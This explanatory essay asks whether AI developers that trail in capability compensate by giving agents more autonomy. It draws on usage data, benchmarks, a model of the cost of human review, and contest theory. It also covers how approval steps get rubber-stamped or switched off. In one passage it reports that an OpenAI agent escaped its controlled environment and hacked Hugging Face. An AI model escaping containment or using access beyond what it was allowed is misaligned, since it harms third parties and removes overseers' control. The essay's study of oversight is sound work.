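# Do actors behind in AI capability compensate by granting systems more autonomy?

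## What it means to be behind and to hand over decisions

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending an email, buying a ticket or changing a file. Whoever deploys one must decide how much it may do before a person approves the step or can stop it. One conjecture about competition in AI is that firms and states with weaker AI compensate by giving their systems more autonomy. If that is right, people are removing human checks from the systems that make the most mistakes.

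Suppose two companies sell agents for shopping and booking online. The agent with the better model asks the customer before it pays, while the one with the weaker model completes the request without asking. A customer in a hurry might well prefer the agent with the weaker model.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty widely used agents from public information up to the end of 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, while Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the smaller company Perplexity, kept going without approval once the user had started it. This is poor evidence that a weaker firm traded safety for convenience. Nearly all the agents in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so Perplexity can trail OpenAI as a developer and still sell an agent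 with an equally good model. Browser agents in general also ran with fewer approvals than chat assistants, whoever made them.

### Behind on what?

A leader is ahead on a stated measure, and a laggard is behind on it. The measure must be stated because the same actor can lead on one and lag on another. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, while China accounted for 69.7% of the world's AI patent filings and installed industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, describes Chinese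 developers narrowing the gap with American models by getting more out of the chips they have.

Market share is different again, since a company can sell a popular product built on a rival's model. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that users don't all choose the smartest system, because they also care about cost, speed, reliability and autonomy. Demand for autonomy gives a firm that can't offer the smartest agent a commercial motive to offer the one that asks users the fewest questions.

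States can also be behind in conventional forces (tanks, aircraft, ships) or in manpower without having weak AI. An army with too few soldiers to approve every strike has a reason to hand decisions to machines even if its AI is the best in the world. The strict form of the conjecture is that actors with worse AI loosen control to make up for it, so evidence from short-handed armies bears on it only indirectly.

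"The AI race" has no single measure. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) don't share a definition of it, and the editors cite an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five races between the United States and China alone. How long the gap lasts probably matters too. Arbel and Tokson observe that the top labs change places on the leaderboards monthly, and a company is unlikely to redesign its approval settings because it fell to second place for three weeks.

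### What the human does

Delegation means handing a decision to a machine or a subordinate. Human oversight is the review, approval, monitoring, or power to interrupt that people keep when they delegate. Autonomy is how much a system may decide and do before a human must approve the action or can stop it.

The easiest way to judge a system's autonomy is by what the human does. Engineers distinguish three arrangements, which the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out. With a human in the loop, the application cannot complete any task unless a person operates it or confirms the action. With a human on the loop, it works more or less alone under normal conditions, while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. With the human out of the loop, no one is there, and the application finishes tasks unaided even when there are errors or unexpected events.

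Finer scales have existed for decades. The history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea, and runs through the levels of driving automation that now anchor regulation of self-driving cars. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

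- Level 1, operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent plan and carry out the work together.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or reaches a step that needs a green light.
- Level 5, observer: the user can only monitor.

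Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a much weaker one run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. The conjecture only makes sense if autonomy and capability can be separated in this way. Some researchers instead measure autonomy by how well an agent performs its tasks, which makes leaders' agents more autonomous by definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists this as one of several approaches.

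Users decide whether to keep the defaults that developers set. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude models as agents, found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of Claude Code sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching the agent work, which gave it more autonomy but kept some oversight.

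Release speed and spending on safety research are poor measures of autonomy, though arguments about AI competition often use them as substitutes for it. Miles Brundage warns, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that rivalry leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, but a company could do that by shortening the tests on a product that still needs the user's permission for everything. A company can also take safety seriously while shipping an agent that works alone for long stretches. Claude Code was the only one of the thirty agents for which Staufer and colleagues found public information on all eight of their safety items, and experienced users often run it with approvals off. Evidence that laggards test less, or publish less about safety, therefore doesn't by itself show that they delegate more.

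### Two claims and a test

The substitution claim is that laggards grant more autonomy to make up for weaker capability. The complement claim is that autonomy follows capability, so leaders delegate more. Both are plausible. A slightly worse agent may still win customers if it needs less of their attention, but a company whose agent rarely fails has the least reason to require human supervision.

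Some of Anthropic's figures fit the complement claim. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The figures on uninterrupted work fit less neatly. The longest stretches (the top tenth of a percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, but they grew smoothly, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone drove the growth. Anthropic concludes that people give its models less latitude than the models could handle. If the same is true of other leaders, a laggard could grant more autonomy than the leader does without exceeding what its own weaker system can manage, which would make substitution less reckless than it sounds. But this evidence comes from one company near the top of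 the rankings, so it can't show how laggards behave.

Rivalry may also push every competitor to delegate more, whether ahead or behind. Arbel and Tokson expect racing to make decision-makers delegate too much to AI agents, at the expense of oversight. Their example is that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Their claim is about competition in general, whereas the substitution claim requires the actor behind to delegate more than the actor ahead.

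Simply checking who grants more autonomy won't settle the matter. Suppose leaders do. Better reliability could produce that result on its own, even if every laggard were loosening its checks as far as it dared. What separates the claims is the autonomy that leaders and laggards grant at equal system reliability. As a simple sketch, write *A* for the autonomy an actor grants, *R* for how reliable its system is on the task, and *G* for how far the actor is behind (zero for the leader):

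*A* = *a* + *bR* + *cG*

The complement claim is true only if *b* is positive, and the substitution claim is true only if *c* is positive. If the laggard's system is less reliable by an amount *D*, the autonomy the laggard grants minus the autonomy the leader grants is *cG* − *bD*. A raw comparison shows only the sign of that difference. Both effects can be real, and the laggard then delegates more only if the pressure of being behind (*cG*) outweighs the caution that a worse system calls for (*bD*). If *c* is zero, reliability explains the whole difference and the substitution claim is false.

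One could compare actors at the dates when their agents reached the same success rate. If a leader's agent reached 95% on some kind of task in January and a laggard's agent did so in August, one would compare the number of approvals the leader required in January with the number the laggard required in August. Fewer approvals in August would support the substitution claim, but not decisively, because customers everywhere may have become used to agents that act alone by then.

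Matching systems on reliability is harder than looking up their rank. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. That rate measures the model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer, a fault that a human reviewer is meant to catch.

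Other differences between leaders and laggards could also affect autonomy. The type of product is the best documented of these confounders. On the five-level scale, Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3, browser agents at 4 to 5, and many of the workflow agents that businesses deploy at 3 to 5. If laggards happen to build browser agents, they will grant more autonomy for reasons unrelated to their rank. The task also matters. In Anthropic's data, a human was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but in only 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply.

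A small company has less to lose from a lawsuit or scandal and less money to pay reviewers, so it may delegate more whether or not its model is weak. Regulation differs by country, and a company's country is correlated with its rank in AI capability. Risk appetite is the hardest to rule out, because a founder who enjoys risk may both enter the market late and skip human approvals, without either choice causing the other. The most convincing evidence would be a firm that dropped approvals after falling behind and restored them after catching up, while its product, its owners and the law stayed the same.

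### Who leads in late 2026

American companies have the strongest models, but their order varies by test and from week to week. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Bogaart and colleagues reported that month that Fable 5.2 had also set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capability index. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which uses 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, while calling it bad at software engineering.

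A company that is behind can catch up within weeks, as Google did. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model scored 50 against the leader's 58. Three weeks later, Google had a model ahead of that leader.

China's lag has lasted much longer. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). However, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily,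 put the gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. When all models score near the top of a test, a gap of a few percent can hide several months of progress, and harder tests produce wider gaps. In the previous version of the index, the leader was 3 points ahead of the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run, as Moonshot intends for Kimi). The October version relies more on private questions, and the best Chinese model it lists, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 points, 12 behind the leader. Even so, Artificial Analysis found that Kimi beat every American model on one of the nine tests, which involves working in a computer terminal.

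The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, but on cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a gap of six to seven months in October. Measuring the lag in months is more useful than measuring it in percentages, because readers can then compare the laggard's current product with the leader's product from that many months earlier.

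## When dropping human review pays for a weaker system

Human review takes time but catches errors. Whether to keep it depends on how often the system errs, how long a check takes, and how much harm an uncaught error does. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates this tradeoff.

Suppose a system completes a task correctly with probability *p* and needs time *t* to do it. A person can check the result in time *h* and catches every error. A correct result is worth 1. A caught error is worth 0, because the firm throws the result away, and an uncaught error costs *L*. If the system waits for each check before it starts the next task, the average value produced per unit of time is:

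- with review: *p* / (*t* + *h*)
- without review: [*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*] / *t*

Dropping review pays when the second expression is larger than the first. Multiplying both by *t* gives *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *pt* / (*t* + *h*), which rearranges to:

*L* < [*h* / (*t* + *h*)] × [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

The first bracket is the share of total time spent on checking. The second is the odds of success, which rise steeply as the success rate approaches 100%. The odds are 4 at a success rate of 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

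Let the task take 10 minutes and the check 20. A leader with a 95% success rate should then drop review if an error costs less than 12.7 times what a success is worth. For a laggard at 80%, the threshold is only 2.7. The hourly value of each firm's work, with a loss of 4 per error and then with a loss of 1, is as follows:

| | With review | Without review, *L* = 4 | Without review, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
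| Leader (95%) | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Laggard (80%) | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |

At a loss of 4, the leader more than doubles its output by dropping review, while the laggard's errors would cancel all the gains from its successes, so only the leader delegates. This is the complement claim, and it holds even if leaders and laggards are equally cautious.

A faster system doesn't help the laggard much. If the task took one minute instead of ten, the laggard's threshold would rise from 2.7 to 3.8. No increase in speed could raise it above 4, which is the odds of success.

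### When the weaker firm drops review too

The calculation changes if other people bear part of the loss from errors. Suppose the laggard bears only a quarter of it, so that each error costs it 1 instead of 4. Unreviewed work now earns it 3.6 an hour, against 1.6 with review, so it drops review too, even though its system hasn't improved. The system makes 1.2 errors an hour, each of which costs customers or bystanders 3, so they lose as much as the laggard earns.

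Shifting losses onto others can make the laggard as willing as the leader to drop review here, but not more willing. The laggard drops review while the leader keeps it only if the laggard bears a much smaller share of the damage. Specifically, the laggard's share divided by the leader's must be below the ratio of their odds of success, which is 4/19, or about 21%. For example, if an error causes a loss of 16, a leader that bears the full loss keeps review, and the laggard drops it only if it bears less than a sixth of the loss.

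A small company with few assets could easily be in that position, however good its model, because it can't pay for damage beyond what it owns.

A shortage of reviewers also makes autonomy more attractive to the laggard. With nobody to check the work, the laggard must either release it unreviewed or not produce it, so autonomy is worthwhile whenever *L* is below *p* / (1 − *p*). This raises the laggard's threshold from 2.7 to 4. At a loss of 3 per error, a laggard with reviewers would use them and earn 1.6 an hour, while one without them would release unreviewed work and earn 1.2. A firm that runs many copies of its agent faces the same choice for each extra result once its reviewers are fully occupied.

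Still, a shortage of reviewers can't make a distant laggard delegate more than a well-staffed leader. In the example, the leader keeps review only when an error costs more than 12.7. At that cost, a laggard with no reviewers loses money on unreviewed work unless its success rate is above about 92.7%, which only a close follower could achieve.

Rewarding relative position alone can reverse the order even for a distant laggard. Suppose the loss from an error rises to 14, so that both firms ought to keep review, and a customer watches them for an hour and hires whichever scores higher, staying with the leader if they tie. With review, each firm completes two tasks, and the laggard wins about 6% of the time. Without review, the laggard attempts six tasks and gets them all right about 26% of the time, which is enough to beat any score the leader can reach with review, but a single error puts its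 score far below zero. Dropping review therefore roughly quadruples the laggard's chance of winning the customer, even though it lowers its average score from 1.6 to −12.

Dropping review is a gamble for rank. The leader has no reason to gamble first, because it keeps the customer about 94% of the time if both firms review. But once the laggard has dropped review, the leader can raise its chance of keeping the customer from 74% to 92% by doing the same. An observer who arrives later may therefore find both firms operating without review, even when the laggard dropped it first.

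### Formal and real authority

Economists studied the same trade with employees in place of software. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss can overrule a subordinate's proposal but must spend effort to learn whether it is any good. The boss keeps investigating until

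(1 − *αe*)*B* = the marginal cost of investigating

where *B* is the value of the best project to the boss, *e* is the probability that the subordinate knows the options, and *α* measures how far the subordinate's favourite project also serves the boss. The left side shrinks as *e* or *α* rises. A boss therefore looks less closely at the proposals of a well-informed subordinate with similar aims, and more closely when the stakes are high. If *e* stands for an AI system's capability and *α* for how well its behaviour fits what its owner wants, this is the complement claim again.

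The review model leaves out rubber-stamping, which Aghion and Tirole explain. A boss who hasn't learned enough to judge a proposal will approve it anyway, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even if the boss formally decides. This is more likely when the boss is overloaded or the work is urgent, because the boss investigates less when a product will soon be obsolete. A laggard that is short of staff and hurrying to ship before the leader's next release faces both pressures. Its agent may still ask for permission at every step, but the person clicking "approve" may no longer read the requests. Counting approval prompts would then understate how much autonomy the laggard grants.

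A firm may let an employee make decisions that nobody can overrule because this gives the employee more incentive to look for good projects. That reason doesn't obviously apply to AI, because software doesn't need the incentive. The argument for AI autonomy therefore depends more on saving the reviewer's time.

The person who checks an AI's work may also have different interests from the person who bears the loss when it fails. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. In its main numerical example, a failure means a loss of 12 for the employer and only 6 for the worker. A rational worker, neither lazy nor overconfident, can then delegate more and check less than the employer would like. Part of the loss can therefore fall on someone other than the decision-maker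 even within a single firm, and a manager who demands results without paying for checking will make the problem worse.

Their model also produces abrupt changes. The worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to how much is delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny improvement in the AI or in the worker's skill at checking can make the worker switch arrangements. Better AI can even reduce some workers' value to their employer, because it gives them an incentive to stop checking. Two firms with almost equally good systems may therefore have very different oversight, so it is risky to infer much about rivalry from one pair of competitors.

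*Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) also points towards the complement claim. It models a provider that sells AI products to users who differ in how much they gain from delegating. The provider sets a price, a ceiling on autonomy, and the richness of the interface for directing and supervising the agent. Over much of the product range, more precise AI leads to more delegation, and it can make the product worth buying for users who previously gained too little. Users who gain most from delegating get both higher autonomy and a richer interface. Caro-Burnett scored 35 AI configurations from May 2026 with ChatGPT's help and found a correlation of 0.55 between autonomy and richness of interface, rising to 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial ones. The configurations were hand-picked, but the correlation is a reason not to treat high autonomy as proof of weak oversight. The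 model has only one provider, so it doesn't show how a trailing competitor would behave.

### Reliability depends on the task

A real system's *p* varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some of the results. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If reviewing took twice as long as the work in each case, the thresholds for dropping review would be 2.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The same company could therefore reasonably stop reviewing its agents' training-run checks but still review all their inference code.

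The best-known measure of how reliability falls with difficulty is the 50% time horizon from METR, an independent evaluator. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. It describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run alone. METR estimates it by giving agents over a hundred software tasks, fitting a curve of success against human completion time, and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

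A 50% success rate is far too low for most unreviewed work. At *p* = 0.5, with checks that take twice as long as the task, dropping review is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is less than two thirds of the value of a success. The time horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. METR doesn't report a horizon at 99%, the level at which many firms would consider dropping review, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

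In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that have checkable answers. This makes the complement claim measurable. A laggard on the same curve but seven months behind, the average lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, could delegate tasks about a quarter as long as the leader's at the same reliability. Routinely delegating tasks as long as the leader's, with similar stakes and no more review than the leader uses, would be evidence of substitution.

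The doubling time is more robust than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

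Benchmarks also overstate what the systems can do, because benchmark tasks are neater than ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated METR horizons at 80% success with data from inside two AI companies and finds the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the problem is that the systems do poorly on work that depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A firm that used the headline horizon to decide when to drop human review would probably drop it much too early.

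### What users and firms do

Most users are more cautious than that. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, while METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. Users are also probably withholding less autonomy than the gap suggests, because a 50% success rate doesn't justify granting much.

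People also seem to grant more autonomy where errors do little harm. On ten-point scales, agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. Few groups of actions scored high on both. These scores are rough, because Claude assigned them and Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from tests. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. This matters for an arrangement that Aghion and Tirole describe, between approval and full delegation, in which the subordinate acts first and the boss steps in only if the damage is large enough to be worth reversing. Experienced Claude Code users, who approve less and interrupt more, have moved towards something similar.

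The user's knowledge affects autonomy too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's led to 12. Differences in the work experts bring explain some of this, but the pattern remained after Anthropic controlled for task type, task value and model family. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or better.

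In the review model, an expert's clear instructions raise *p*, which favours dropping review. But an expert can also check the work faster, which favours keeping it. If review took 5 minutes instead of 20, the leader's threshold would fall from 12.7 to 6.3. Actions per prompt don't measure how carefully the user checked the result, so the data can't show which effect is stronger. They do show that autonomy can vary a great deal without any difference between developers. A laggard whose customers are mostly beginners may appear cautious only because beginners ask for less.

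Many businesses restrict even their most advanced AI agents. Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research surveyed 500 large firms, and almost 60% said their most advanced agents were doing simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys and HfS conclude that containment, not capability, currently limits agents, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). The published figures don't separate firms with strong AI from firms with weak AI, so they don't test either claim. But they count against the idea that competition forces everyone to delegate as much as the technology allows.

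### What the model leaves out

Reviewers miss some errors, and if they catch only a fraction *q*, the first bracket of the threshold becomes *h* / (*h* + *qt*). Reviewers who catch half the errors raise the laggard's threshold from 2.7 to 3.2, so with a loss of 4 the laggard should still keep them. The threshold rises more when checking is quick compared with the task, or when tired reviewers catch almost nothing. In that last case, review still takes time, and dropping it gives up very little safety.

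Errors are also correlated. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A laggard that can tell in advance which tasks its system always gets right could drop review on those alone, even if the system's average success rate is low. The firms that confine agents to rules-based work may be doing this. But correlation also means that a thousand copies of an agent can make the same mistake at the same time, and that a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

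*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a conceptual model in which later actions build on earlier mistakes, so the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions left unreviewed. In this model, if the harm from one action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm is 80% of the review cost, the figure falls to 8%. The simpler model has firms review either every action or none, while this one allows partial review, so the autonomy a firm grants becomes a matter of degree.

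The simple model also uses the same *L* for leader and laggard, although a more capable system may do more damage when it fails. Business Standard reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A weaker agent might not have escaped. If losses grow with capability as fast as the odds of success do, the leader's advantage in the model disappears, and the leader has as much reason as the laggard to keep its reviewers.

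Rare disasters are the hardest to allow for, because a firm can't learn their cost from ordinary experience. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost 1 each and the remaining one costs 10,000. The average loss is then about 11, which is under the leader's threshold of 12.7 but far over the laggard's 2.7. The laggard's system would make 1,000 errors in about 21 weeks if it worked unreviewed for 40 hours a week. Until the disaster came, every error the firm saw would cost 1, and dropping review would clearly seem to be a success.

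Knowing the true odds might not change the laggard's decision. If its assets are worth only 500, bankruptcy caps its losses at that amount, and its own average loss per error is about 1.5. It would then drop review even if the law made it fully liable.

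## Why contestants who trail take bigger risks

When a contest rewards only rank, a contestant who is behind can gain from gambling. If second place gets nothing, losing by a hundred points is no worse than losing by one, so a gamble that usually widens the loss can still be worth taking for its small chance of winning. A firm that can't pay for a disaster has a similar incentive, because its losses stop at the value of its assets.

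Take a laggard that finishes 10 points behind the leader on average, with a final gap that varies around that figure in a bell curve. If the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points, the laggard wins about 2% of the time. If the laggard switches to a riskier approach that raises the standard deviation to 20, it wins 31% of the time, though it still finishes 10 points behind on average. In general, a laggard with an average deficit *d* and a standard deviation *s* wins with probability

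Φ(−*d* / *s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Only the ratio of *d* to *s* matters, so a gamble can be worth taking even if it makes the average result worse. In this example, the riskier approach beats the safe one until it pushes the average deficit from 10 points to 40.

The leader, by contrast, does better by avoiding risk. The laggard's gamble cuts the leader's chance of winning from 98% to 69%, and any variance the leader adds will cut it further.

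How much the laggard gains depends on how far back it is:

| Average deficit | Chance of winning, standard deviation 5 | Chance of winning, standard deviation 20 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 16% | 40% | 24 |
| 10 | 2% | 31% | 29 |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 16% | 16 |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.6% | 0.6 |

The gain from gambling peaks at a deficit of about 9 points. A contestant who is level gains nothing from variance, and one who is 50 points behind will almost certainly lose either way. If gambling had no downside, even the contestant 50 points behind would do it for the extra 0.6% chance of winning. But suppose it carries a risk of accident that is as bad for the trailing contestant as losing 5% of the prize. That contestant then gambles only if it is between about 1 and 33 points behind. So the simple theory predicts that contestants take the most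 risk when they are behind but close enough to have a real chance of winning.

Dropping human review can be a gamble of this kind. In the earlier example of a customer who watches two agents for an hour, it gave the laggard an average score of −12 but improved its chance of winning, because it raised the standard deviation from 0.6 to 14.7. This advantage depends on the contest being short. Over 100 hours, the laggard would average −1,200 without review, with a standard deviation of only 147, while a leader that kept review would average 190. Luck evens out over many independent tasks, so the laggard would have to score more than nine standard deviations above its own average to match the leader's.

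Autonomy is therefore a useful gamble for a trailing contestant mainly when a few results decide the contest, as in a product demonstration or a battle. The gamble can also be useful over a longer period if the system's errors are correlated, because the luck then doesn't even out. A company that sells routine office work to customers who monitor it for a year has much less to gain.

### Contests that go on for a while

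Rivals usually choose more than once, and they can see who is ahead. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (2004; journal version 2007), Cabral and Anderson model two players whose relative position is a single number that changes over time. Each player continuously earns a payoff that rises with its position but stays between a floor and a ceiling. The players' choices affect how much the position fluctuates, but not its average drift. In the equilibrium they find (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

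Trailing players take bigger risks because payoffs have a floor and a ceiling. A player near the ceiling gains little from extending its lead and loses a lot if the lead disappears. A player near the floor loses little by falling further behind and gains a lot by catching up. Patience matters because an impatient player cares only about payoffs close to its current position, where a small loss may hurt more than a small gain helps, even if the player is behind.

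Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both players take risks while neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. This matters for AI because the top American developers often change places. If the condition holds for them, all of them should be taking large risks, and finding that the second-place firm does so would be little evidence of the effect of being second.

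Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, also finds that the leader in a race chooses a low-variance technology and the laggard a high-variance one. He proves this under sufficient conditions, so it may not hold in every race. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, similarly find that a contestant in a weak position should maximise the variability of its performance and one in a strong position should minimise it, though an intermediate level is sometimes best. A contestant can be weak because of low average performance, a large handicap or poor results so far. An AI company with a mediocre model and one with a good model but few customers could therefore both have a reason to take bigger risks.

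In Cabral and Anderson's model nobody can leave, so a player who falls hopelessly behind keeps taking risks. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, adds the option of quitting. The title refers to the long, desperate throw that an American football team makes when it is about to lose. Two contestants pay a running cost to stay in the race, and whoever is ahead when it ends takes the whole prize. The race can end at any moment with constant probability. Each contestant's progress *k* changes according to

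d*k* = (1 + *aπ*) d*t* + *aσ* d*w*

where *a* is 0 for the safe action and 1 for the risky one. The safe action produces steady progress at a rate of 1. The risky action changes the average rate by *π* and adds random movement d*w* of size *σ*.

The follower quits once the gap reaches a certain size. Until then it always takes the risky action, even if *π* is negative and the gamble slows it down on average. The leader always plays safe if *π* is zero or negative, and always gambles if *π* is high enough relative to *σ*, because the risky action is then a good investment. In between, the leader gambles only when the follower is about to quit, because success would then drive the follower out and failure would rarely put the leader behind. The leader in Cabral and Anderson's model has no such motive, since its rival can't quit and its own gambles can't raise its average progress.

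The follower will fall further behind before quitting if the prize is larger, and will quit sooner if staying in the race costs more or the gamble is worse. With a terrible gamble, it stays only while it is nearly level, and with no gamble at all, it leaves as soon as it falls slightly behind. The "however poor the gamble" result is therefore weaker than it sounds, because followers with only poor gambles don't stay in the race for long.

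Liu's cases also suggest that laggards that compensate with autonomy should be easiest to identify on tasks where skipping review hurts progress on average. If running agents without review greatly speeds up progress on average, leaders and laggards should both do it, and they will look alike. A laggard that drops approvals on tasks where this hurts average progress, while the leader keeps them, is behaving like Liu's follower.

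Liu offers both contestants the same gamble, but in the review arithmetic the laggard's gamble was worse than the leader's because the laggard's system made more mistakes. In the equation *A* = *a* + *bR* + *cG*, contest theory gives a reason to expect *c*, the effect of being behind, to be positive, but it does not address *b*, the effect of reliability. These models also leave out harm to bystanders and the possibility of a disaster that affects both rivals.

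### A different path, even if it is a worse one

A laggard can also gamble by doing something different from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets that choose between two paths, where each success moves a firm one step forward. If both take the same path, they succeed or fail together. In Cabral's example, if two laboratories looking for a better superconductor test the same ceramic, it works for both or for neither. If the firms take different paths, their results are independent.

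Suppose the better path succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. If both firms take the better path, they succeed or fail together, so the gap between them never changes, which suits the leader. If the trailing firm takes the other path, the gap narrows by one step in 22.5% of rounds and widens by one step in 27.5%. The trailing firm loses ground on average, but it gains some chance of catching up.

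The leader wants to copy the laggard, and the laggard wants to avoid being copied, so both must choose unpredictably. When the paths are equally good, both firms choose at random with equal odds. When one path is slightly better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the laggard less than half the time, and the expected gap between them grows. Cabral's main proof requires the leader to be well ahead already and the paths to be almost equally promising. If one path is much better, both firms take it.

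This theory doesn't straightforwardly support the substitution claim. It predicts that a firm that is behind will want to differ from the leader, but whether that means granting more autonomy depends on what the leader does. If the leader's agents ask for permission at every step, the trailing firm can differ by offering an agent that doesn't ask. But if the leader's agents already run unattended, the trailing firm might instead sell closer supervision to customers who have had a bad experience.

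The number of competitors also matters. Cabral compares his two-player race to a sailing race between two boats, where the leader can protect its lead by copying the boat behind. With many boats, the leader can't copy them all, and its best strategy is much less clear. He suspects the same is true of research races. AI has more than two serious competitors, so the two-player result is at best a rough guide.

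### Weightlifters who trail

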